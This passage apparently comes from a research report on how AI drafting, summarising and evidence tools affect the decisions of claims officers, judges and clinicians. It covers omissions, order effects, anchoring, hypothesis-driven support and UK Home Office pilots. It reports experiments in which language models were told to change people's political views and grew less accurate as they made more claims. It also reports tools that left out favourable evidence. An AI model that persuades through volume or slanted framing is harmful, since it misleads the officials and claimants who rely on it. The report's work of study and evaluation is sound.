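The same experiment has some evidence on omissions earlier in the process, during the search. ChatGPT's explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to settle a claim, but 67.6% of the time when something was missing. Participants who saw evidence of any kind were also less accurate when something was missing. Claims with missing evidence may have been harder, but a gap in the search would probably mislead both the model and its reader.

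People may also draw conclusions when a tool shows no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared how 259 clinicians performed alone, with every AI prediction, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but it led to more false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that is present. Perhaps some clinicians took the absence of a prediction to mean there was nothing to find. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which a tool in a hospital could not do.

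### Omissions in decisions for US veterans' families

FedScoop's article on AI at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) mentioned faulty decisions and letters. These came from a simpler system than the drafting tool in the disability example, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The system extracts data from scanned documents, such as death certificates, and applies rules that staff wrote in advance. If a claim satisfies every rule, the system grants a monthly benefit to the veteran's survivor, authorises the payment and writes the letter without any human decision. It sends claims that it cannot grant to staff.

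The inspectors examined a sample of 160 grants, from an estimated 8,100 that the system made between September 2023 and August 2024. None of the decisions listed the evidence properly. Most mentioned only the death certificate and left out other evidence, such as the documents showing that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. In 145 cases, the letter also omitted the findings in the survivor's favour, and usually referred to a generic attachment about the law instead. The inspectors estimated that, across all the grants, at least 8,000 decisions or letters had faulty accounts of the evidence and at least 7,000 letters omitted favourable findings.

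All the decisions were grants, so these omissions did not steer anyone towards a refusal. The evidence supported most of the grants, although the inspectors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. The harm from a missing finding would come later, when officials review the claim again. Favourable findings bind those officials unless the findings were clearly wrong, but a survivor who doesn't know about a finding may not be able to rely on it.

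The department's benefits administration replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But its pension staff had agreed with the inspectors that evidence and findings were missing. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month without changing the system.

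An earlier VA tool is closer to the disability example. Fox News reported that, from December 2021, the tool collected blood-pressure readings from treatment records and summarised them for staff, who made the final decision on each claim. The inspector general found that incomplete data in the summaries had led to several incorrect decisions. The staff in those cases had the authority to decide differently but were working from incomplete evidence.

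### Order and grouping

Even a draft that links to all 12 passages can mislead an officer who stops reading early. If she stops after eight, for example, she will put the probability that the claimant can work at about 90% if the draft begins with the seven passages that favour capacity, and at about 10% if it begins with the five against. In principle, the order would make no difference if she read all 12, because their weights add up to the same total in any order.

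The order of arguments also seems to affect people who hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judging debates were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Grouping passages can distort the total in a similar way. A draft might give each of the seven passages for capacity its own numbered finding and put the other five under one heading, "Some records mention limitations". An officer who counts that heading as one passage will again arrive at about 90%, even though the draft includes every passage. A single heading is sometimes right, for instance if all five passages repeat one doctor's opinion, but the officer would have to open them to find out.

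No experiment seems to have directly tested how grouping affects officials. The nearest evidence is research on whether people find a case more convincing when it contains more separate claims.

### How the number of claims affects persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned the models to one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

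Presenting facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models that made more claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Another language model with web access rated the claims, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of them (a correlation of 0.84).

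However, the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that a long list of true findings, in a draft with accurate links, can be just as persuasive as a list that contains errors.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had practised against the AI. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and beat these debaters by 4.1 points. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and had no advantage. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims they received was almost unrelated to whether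 they felt their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

Neither set of experiments varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. For example, slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave people more time to think of objections. The researchers suggest that more claims might persuade because each adds something, because one of many happens to suit the listener, or because people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last would clearly be a mistake in a benefits office, where the officer is supposed to add up the evidence.

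The participants were also members of the public giving opinions on politics, with no file to check and no claimant whose income depended on the answer. A draft refusal also resembles a fixed text more than a conversation, and in the 2025 experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. These results are a reason to test officers with short and long drafts of the same case, but we can't predict from them how much the length would matter. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, but this wouldn't help a claimant whose officer signs the refusal the same afternoon.

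### The wording of a summary and the framing of the question

A tool can change a reader's impression without leaving out a record. A summary could report the physiotherapist's note that the claimant can stand for ten minutes as "able to stand unaided" or as "unable to stand for longer than ten minutes". Both are true, and both could link to the same line. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) distinguishes this kind of slant from cherry-picking, which means presenting only the facts that support one account and omitting readily available contrary facts. Presenting a fact without the background a reader needs to understand it also favours whatever interpretation that background would have undermined.

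Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment separately varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal did not.

A summary by GPT-4o could still sway a judge, because a model can be unaffected by a sympathetic description and yet write one that influences its reader. Professional judges seem to be open to such influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which judges or jurors showed framing effects, anchoring (being drawn towards a figure they have already seen) and confirmation bias.

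The framing of the question matters even more, because the weight of a passage depends on the hypotheses the officer is comparing. A note that the claimant cooks dinner for her family has some weight if the question is whether she can do any work at all. It has very little if the question is whether she can keep a full-time job, and a record of how often she has to rest becomes much more important. A tool that chooses the question therefore also determines which 12 passages are relevant, and it could have 100% coverage on the wrong question.

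Someone who notices an odd framing can correct it, but people may not notice. In *Invisible Judgments*, US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which framing and anchoring influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. She adds that judges can sometimes compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to, but that general awareness of bias does not seem to be enough.

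### Starting from a finished draft

An article from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has already let the AI set the direction, framing and theory of the case, and that editing the draft is no substitute for thinking. This opinion is plausible, but the closest experiments support it less than one might expect.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a custom version of ChatGPT. Some received its opinion before giving their own, while others gave their own first. In both groups, the tool then compared the two opinions, pointing out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with the usual resources, who averaged 75%.

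The AI's opinion could have anchored the clinicians who saw it first in a harmful way without lowering their average scores. The AI scored 90% on its own, so being drawn towards its answer would usually have helped them, and this could have masked a loss on the cases it got wrong. The written comparison may also have helped clinicians move away from a bad first opinion, but an officer with a drafted refusal gets no such comparison.

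In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosing kidney disease included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it. They rarely changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the larger problem seems to have been that clinicians underused good advice.

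Anchoring may be stronger when a draft contains a number. Dominguez Braswell cites another study, in which irrelevant figures skewed the damages and sentences that judges set. A draft arbitral award that names a sum could anchor the arbitrator even if they rewrite all the reasoning. To test this, researchers could give arbitrators the same file and the same draft with different sums, and have some write down their own figure before seeing the draft. The trials with planted errors show that wrong advice misleads people, but they don't show whether it does more harm when people see it before forming their own view.

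### What a law clerk has already decided

Judges relied on other people's selections long before language models existed. A law clerk often prepares a bench memo, which summarises a case for the judge before a hearing or ruling. As Dominguez Braswell describes it, the clerk reads the record, frames the issues, puts the events in order and selects the legal authorities. Each step is a small judgement that makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see, and the judge accepts most of these judgements without examining them individually. Dominguez Braswell writes that "much of the deciding has already happened" by the time the judge rules.

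Dominguez Braswell thinks AI tools could make this worse, because they go through the same steps in seconds and present only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented citations. But she thinks a tool could also make the steps visible. It might ask the judge to frame the issue, then show her framing next to the parties' so that she can see whether she has copied one side's brief. Dominguez Braswell acknowledges that a badly designed prompt could reinforce a judge's first instinct instead of testing it, and that developers would need to check whether such features work.

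Human clerks also select evidence, and we still regard the judges they work for as deciding their own cases. In the disability file, an assistant who picked the same seven passages would mislead the officer just as much as the tool does. If there is a reason to worry more about the tool, it must be how many cases it affects, how similar its mistakes are, or how easily someone can examine its choices.

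A single model may prepare cases for a whole court system, whereas a clerk works for one judge at a time. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts and ran an experiment in which some of 1,559 judges in 118 courts received access to it. In the United States, more than 60% of 112 federal judges in a survey had used one of a set of popular AI tools at least once in their judicial work, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), but using a tool once doesn't mean relying on it for a bench memo.

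Uniformity matters most when a second person is supposed to catch the first person's mistakes. Suppose a clerk misses a decisive passage in 10% of files, and a different clerk prepares the appeal. If the second clerk has the same miss rate and the two clerks' errors are independent, both miss the passage in only 1% of files. If a tool with that miss rate prepares both stages and misses the same passages each time, the omission survives in 10% of files, because the appeal involves no fresh look at the evidence.

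On the other hand, differences between people are not good in themselves. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. A claimant who loses because of the judge she was assigned is no better off than one who loses because of a uniform tool. A uniform mistake is also easier to correct, since one change to the software fixes it everywhere, but the agency still has to make that change. The VA's system left evidence off the list in 2020, and inspectors were still finding similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

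It is less clear whether a clerk's choices are easier to examine than a tool's. A judge can ask her clerk why a witness is missing from the memo, and after a year together she probably knows what the clerk tends to overlook. She can't rely on a model's account of what it used. But with a tool, unlike a person, an agency can log every passage the search returned, change one record and run the tool again, or compare the selections in thousands of cases to see whether they favour one side.

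All of that requires someone to look for what is missing, and existing checks often don't cover omissions. The VA's quality checklist for automated decisions did not cover favourable findings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar gap in software that checks AI-written clinical notes. One checker already in use had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting the instruction did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the checker's score to 0.556, where 0.5 is chance. The same checker scored 0.89 on content that was present in the notes. Until such software improves, the most dependable way for an agency to find omissions is to have people read a sample of files in full, without seeing the draft, and list the passages they would want the officer to see.

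## Showing evidence without a recommendation

A developer who worries that a draft will steer the claims officer could give her the evidence without a conclusion. In hypothesis-driven support, the person names a hypothesis, such as "this claimant cannot work", and the tool returns evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes the main argument for this design, which he calls evaluative AI.

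Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, with equally good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the case for and against it. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He thinks most decision-support tools are like Bluster.

### Miller's argument

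The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A tool that recommends an answer and then defends it takes control away from the person deciding.
2. People tend to follow such recommendations blindly or ignore them, and explanations do little to change this.
3. People naturally decide by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence about them.
4. So a tool that supplies evidence about the person's own hypotheses will help more than one that recommends an answer.

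Miller uses "control" to mean being able to choose which options to get feedback on. An officer who doubts a drafted refusal can read the tool's reasons for refusing, but gets little help working out whether an award would be better. This is a fair criticism of many tools, but it doesn't show that they should hide their recommendations. A draft could recommend refusal and still link to all 12 relevant passages. The poll doesn't show this either, because people can prefer a design that doesn't help them. Miller himself mentions an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

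The premise that people follow or ignore recommendations without engaging with the reasons is too strong as a general rule. Miller cites several studies in which people barely engaged with explanations, but he also cites exceptions and notes that the studies mostly tested members of the public on low-stakes decisions. Sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study reject wrong answers, and participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study used explanations that made hard mazes easier to check. People seem to engage with a tool's reasons when doing so is useful and takes little effort.

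Miller relies on research by Klein and colleagues for the claim about how people decide. They found that expert decision-makers used intuition to narrow the options to a few and then looked for evidence about each. Miller also describes Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every explanation did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best.

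But this describes what good decision-makers do. If an officer tends to look for support for her first guess, a tool that fits how she already thinks could make that habit worse. The argument alone therefore doesn't show that the design improves decisions, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

Miller also limits his claim to decisions with medium or high stakes that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. An arbitrator with one large dispute fits his description. A claims officer with a long queue also makes high-stakes decisions, but she makes them often and has little time for each, so his argument may not apply to her at all.

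### How the procedure works

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights three likely ones: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.
2. The doctor chooses one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma.
3. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric and itchy, and its colour has recently changed).
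4. The doctor does the same for another diagnosis, or asks for evidence that favours one over the other.
5. She decides, using the evidence and her own knowledge.

Shortening the list in step 1 saves time. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites an experiment in which people classified images more accurately when shown the most likely options. But a doctor who trusts the shortlist may never consider the other four diagnoses, so the tool still influences the outcome before she has chosen a hypothesis. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues propose a framework that lets users explore every possible outcome, which avoids this risk but gives them more to read.

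Step 3 depends on how many of the relevant passages the tool finds. In the disability file, the officer might begin with the hypothesis that the claimant cannot work. A tool that finds all 12 relevant passages will show her five for it and seven against. If the tool finds only the seven relevant passages that the draft linked to, she will see one for it and six against, and will probably refuse the claim as confidently as she would have with the draft. She may even be more confident, since nobody recommended a refusal and the conclusion seems to be her own.

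### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the design on 302 people recruited online. Each participant used six features, such as age, location and quality of construction, to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A simple statistical model also predicted each house's price and calculated how strongly each feature supported each price level. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

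One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three possible prices, also without the prediction. Participants divided 100 points of likelihood among the three prices, and the researchers scored their answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better.

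| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for every price | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

Compared with the usual recommendation, the hypothesis-driven design reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points but raised under-reliance by about 7. It also gave the best Brier score and took participants no longer. Showing the evidence for a prediction but hiding the prediction worked badly, apparently because participants struggled to interpret evidence without knowing which price it concerned.

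In the last two rows, "reliance" means how often participants' answers matched the model's prediction, which they were not shown. They could have worked out the prediction from the evidence for every price. Because the researchers had balanced the data so that the three prices were equally common, the model's prediction is the price with the highest total weight of evidence. Anyone who roughly added up the evidence would usually arrive at the same answer.

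This makes the design vulnerable when the evidence is misleading. Le and colleagues ran a second experiment with 95 people, who also explained their answers in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium, but the actual price was high. On most questions, this group used the model's evidence more than the other two groups did, which helped when the evidence was good and hurt when it wasn't.

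### How accurate the tool has to be

The model was wrong half the time, so the experiment favoured any design that made people agree with it less. The reliance rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better tool. Suppose the decision is between two options, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, and let *p* be the share of the tool's answers that are right. The share of correct decisions is then:

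- With a recommendation: 82.2*p* + 26.1(1 − *p*)
- Hypothesis-driven: 75.6*p* + 46.7(1 − *p*)

People would make the same share of decisions correctly with a recommendation as with only the evidence when *p* is about 76%. If the tool is right 90% of the time, people with a recommendation would make 76.6% of decisions correctly, against 72.7% for people with only the evidence. With three options, someone who rejects a wrong price may choose the other wrong one. If people chose at random between the remaining two, the break-even point would fall to about 61%.

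The estimate assumes that people would respond to a 90% accurate tool as they did to one that was right half the time, which is unlikely. But Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed the same kind of trade-off.

Kornowicz tested a two-option decision, whether someone earned more than the median income. His 375 participants, all in Germany, saw 20 personal characteristics for each of four people and estimated the probability that the person did. They received £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. The model was right about 15 of the 20 people whose details he used, or 75%. This is almost exactly the break-even point, so one would expect little difference between the designs. One group could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, the version closest to Miller's proposal.

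| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the people with evidence on request did only slightly better than guessing. The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. The designs may still differ in how well they work, since four estimates per person give a noisy score, but these results show no sign of the improvement that Le and colleagues found.

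Any of several differences between the studies might explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed the evidence without waiting for participants to ask, and their model made more mistakes. They also had no unaided group, so they could not tell whether the hypothesis-driven design was better than no tool. Miller co-wrote that paper, while Kornowicz tested the idea independently.

In both experiments, the evidence was a feature, such as a house's age or a person's working hours, with a number or sentence describing its effect on the model. People had no records to open and read. An officer can disagree with a physiotherapist's note because it is old or because the physiotherapist examined the claimant only briefly, but she has no such grounds for disagreeing with a bar on a chart. Showing passages from records might therefore make hypothesis-driven support work better than it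 did in these experiments, though they would also take longer to read.

### Skin lesions

The same group has extended the approach to images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets a user upload a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and choose a diagnosis. The tool then identifies features that doctors recognise, such as reddish structures or irregular pigmentation, and shows how much weight each gives to that diagnosis.

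In the accompanying study, participants diagnosed lesions with two versions of the tool, one recommendation-driven and one hypothesis-driven. They then rated their preference and discussed the quality of the evidence in an interview. *Domain 2*, the online supplement, describes these tasks and questions but gives no figures for accuracy or reliance. It also lists the seven features the tool checks for, including lines made by hair.

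Hair doesn't indicate whether a lesion is cancerous, but a model might have learned to give it weight. In their paper on house prices, Le and colleagues use dense hair as an example of evidence that a clinician should ignore, however much weight the model gives it. A doctor can remove the effect of the hair if she sees the features separately, but not if she sees only "melanoma". She could do this just as well if the tool showed the same features below a recommendation, so the example supports showing evidence, not withholding the recommendation.

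### Before, alongside or after

A tool can also show its recommendation at different times. An officer who opens a finished draft sees the recommendation before forming her own view. If the tool lets her ask for it while she works on the file, she can see it as she forms her view. If she has to record a decision first, she sees it afterwards.

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a decision before they can adopt the tool's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in 2021. People had to ask for the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer and then decide whether to change it. According to Miller, these designs slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but overall performance did not differ significantly. He also objects that the tool still explains only its own recommendation.

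Later studies suggest that whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own affects which mistakes they make more than how many. Le and colleagues summarise research by Fogliato and colleagues in which radiologists read medical images with an AI. Those who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, but more likely to be influenced by it. Those who gave their own answer first made less use of the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate. Accuracy was about the same in either order in another study by Fogliato, which did not involve radiologists, and in the earlier trial with a custom version of ChatGPT.

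Deciding before seeing a tool's advice doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, but when the tool was wrong they still abandoned about a third of their right answers. But a first answer leaves a record of what the person thought without the tool. An agency could use these records to see how often the tool changes its officers' minds and, once it knows the right answers, whether the changes are improvements.

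After reaching a decision, judges in UK immigration tribunals may use AI to check it against summaries of the evidence. A tool used only at that point can't have anchored the decision. It might flag that the judge has not dealt with a medical report, for example, while there is still time to correct the omission. But the check can't reveal a passage that the summaries leave out. If the judge also worked from those summaries, the decision and the check will have the same gap, and the judge may take the lack of warnings as a sign that the decision covers everything.

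A judge who has already written a decision may be reluctant to reopen it after a warning and may look for a sentence to add instead. The check would then improve the written reasons but not the decision. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to count how often warnings change the result and how often they change the text.

### Nine infants in a Norwegian hospital

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months observing the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants. To limit the effect on treatment, the developers could show the clinicians the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's further care.

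The developers first showed the clinicians a single percentage for each infant. For the first infant it was 1%, which agreed with the clinicians' assessment, and they barely reacted. For the second it was also 1%, but the specialist was slightly worried and had decided to call the child back in three months. She asked to see what in the video had led the model to that figure.

At the clinic, the developers watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until all three saw the same sign. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video. With the third infant, the graph led the clinicians to the last 30 seconds, where they saw a clenched fist. There were no other signs, so they judged that it was probably a coincidence.

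The eighth infant was the most informative case. The clinicians had concluded that the risk was low, but the tool then estimated it at 76%. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

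The tool did give a prediction, although Sporsem and colleagues present the case as an example of Miller's approach. The clinicians valued being able to compare the prediction quickly with their own judgement, much as a link to a passage lets an officer compare a finding with the record. The case therefore supports showing evidence after a first decision more than it supports leaving out the recommendation.

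The study also shows a limit of checking afterwards. The clinicians looked hardest when the tool disagreed with them. If they and the tool had both missed a sign, the agreement would have reassured them, and the graph would not have directed them to the part of the video that showed it. The study also cannot show whether the extra attention to the eighth infant was justified, because clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is between one and two. It examined how the clinicians came to trust the tool, not whether their decisions improved.

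### First guesses and limited time

An officer who can choose her own hypothesis may look only for evidence that supports it. The tool might also strengthen her first guess before she looks for any evidence. Kourtidis et al. (2022) raise the possibility that physicians who see their own hypothesis in a list of suggested diagnoses become more confident in it and question it less. Fewer than half the students who used Kambhamettu and colleagues' unfolding citations selected directly contradictory excerpts.

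Kornowicz's results are slightly more reassuring. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened both sides for all four estimates, usually opening the second side within a few seconds of the first. They didn't look only at the side they agreed with, though they may not have given both equal attention. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the evidence against a hypothesis as soon as the officer chooses it, instead of waiting for her to ask.

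Time is a more serious problem in a busy office. Kornowicz's participants took about 25% longer with evidence on request than with no help or a bare recommendation. Miller expects his design to require more mental effort, and he admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He argues that people will engage more if they control what they look at. In Kornowicz's study, however, more than a third of the people with that control did not always open both sides, even though they could earn more for accurate answers.

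### The cost of withholding a good recommendation

Good advice from AI can improve skin cancer diagnosis. Stanford University (2024) reports that healthcare practitioners without AI correctly identified about 75% of people who had skin cancer, while those with AI identified about 81.1%. Those with AI also correctly ruled out cancer more often (86.1% against 81.5%). A tool that showed only evidence might keep some of this benefit, but not necessarily all of it.

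Medical students, nurse practitioners and primary care doctors gained the most from the AI, so they would probably also lose the most if it stopped giving recommendations. But inexperienced people can also be the most vulnerable to wrong advice, as the experiment with 27 radiologists showed. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia, which likewise found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations depend on the user's expertise. A design that suits a specialist may therefore be wrong for a trainee.

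One alternative is to show how certain the tool is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people's reliance on a tool improved significantly when they saw a measure of its certainty. The paper also warns that adding questions for users to consider could lead to overthinking or under-reliance.

Another option is to give a recommendation only when the tool is likely to be right. Ma and colleagues tried this in 2023, while still showing explanations in every case, and Kornowicz reports that it reduced over-reliance. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the tool was right in 95% of the routine files and 70% of those with conflicting specialist reports. The estimated break-even point of 76% lies between these two rates. If the rates from the house-price experiment applied, withholding the recommendation would lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the routine files and raise it by between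 1 and 2 points in the others.

An agency that did this would have to tell its officers why some files have no recommendation. Otherwise an officer might assume that such a file is easy, as clinicians may have done in the study of selective predictions, when she needs to read it with particular care.

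## What pilots in public agencies and tribunals measured

Several public bodies already use AI tools to prepare real cases. Published evaluations mostly cover how long cases took, what staff thought of the tool, and whether a sample of decisions passed a quality check, rather than officers' over-reliance on it. Measuring over-reliance requires outputs known to be wrong and a comparison group without the tool, both of which the experiments had. A log of which records the officers opened would also help.

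### The Home Office pilots

Between May and December 2024, the UK Home Office tried two tools with caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other is a chat-based search tool that finds and summarises the department's policy information on the claimant's country. The summariser gave no references to the transcript. The search tool did give references, and caseworkers still had to open the full policy document before deciding. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

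| | Interview summariser | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

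The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the summariser and about 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision.

The survey results for the summariser come from 26 people, because the Home Office left out a second survey that too few people answered. Of the 26, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Users of the search tool were happier with its content. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that it represented the policy documents accurately.

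Reviewers checked the quality of a selection of the decisions (a "dip-sample") and recorded which ones they sustained. In both pilots, the share sustained was similar with and without the tool, and none of the reasons for not sustaining a decision concerned the summariser. The Home Office does not state how many decisions the reviewers examined or what that share was.

### Whether the tools influenced decisions

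The Home Office concluded that users felt neither tool had influenced their decisions. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summariser thought it had influenced their decisions or could do so, because it did not replace any stage of the process.

This is hard to reconcile with the tools' purpose. Users also said that the summary oriented them to the basis of the claim, and a summary that does this for a 50-page transcript has probably affected what they noticed in it. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 13 April 2026, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) described AI as providing caseworkers with information that "further informs outcomes". Information that informs outcomes must influence at least some decisions.

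The caseworkers may have meant only that the summary never changed their minds. But they could not have known this in the cases that matter most. A caseworker who overlooks a detail because the summary left it out doesn't notice the influence and thinks she understood the case.

Caseworkers with the summariser must have saved time by reading the transcript faster or reading less of it, because reading the summary and then the transcript as carefully as before would have taken longer. This may be harmless, since the Home Office intended the tool partly for caseworkers returning to a case, who may only need a reminder. But over-reliance would produce the same saving, and the two can't be distinguished from the pilot's results.

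The quality check could not settle the matter either, because the Home Office had technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did. The specialists removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the applicants, but it also removed the cases most likely to reveal over-reliance, those in which a caseworker might have followed a wrong summary. If the 334 logged cases were the ones whose summaries passed, the specialists removed about 33 summaries.

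Suppose the specialists missed a serious fault in 1% of the summaries, about three of the 334 cases, and the caseworker followed the summary to a wrong decision each time. The over-reliance rate would be 100%, but the share of sound decisions would fall by less than one percentage point. Even if the reviewers had examined every logged case and normally upheld about 90% of decisions, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded about 10 points.

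Leaving the faulty summaries in would have made the check only slightly more sensitive. If 9% of summaries were wrong, one fault in four was decisive, and caseworkers followed every faulty summary, the share of sound decisions would fall by about 2 percentage points. When a tool is usually right, average decision quality is a poor measure of over-reliance, so evaluators have to examine separately the cases where the tool was wrong.

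The Home Office acknowledges several of these limits: the pilots were small, the units were chosen because they were available rather than representative, and all the methods used self-reporting. For the summariser, it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but had too few cases to test other groups fully. It recommends continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

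### Why the two tools do not test links

The difference between the 37 minutes saved and the 23 does not isolate the benefit of having references, because the two tools did different jobs in different units. The search tool replaced a hunt through a collection of policy documents, while the summariser shortened the reading of a single transcript. Nor do minutes saved measure reliance, because a link can save time by making a check quicker or by making the caseworker feel that no check is necessary.

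In interviews, some caseworkers said the summariser saved them little time because it had no references. Presumably they wanted to check statements and had to search the transcript for them. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office says they could reconsider this. The lack of links seems to have slowed down the people who checked, but the pilot doesn't show how many did.

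An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues comes closer to a proper comparison. They gave US law students AI highlighting, AI summaries or no AI help with private-law tasks, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without reducing the measured quality of the work, whereas summaries did not change performance. This suggests that pointing readers to the right passage can be more useful than summarising it. But highlighting keeps readers in the original document, so the result may not apply to summaries with links, which they can read without opening the sources.

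### The rollout in 2026

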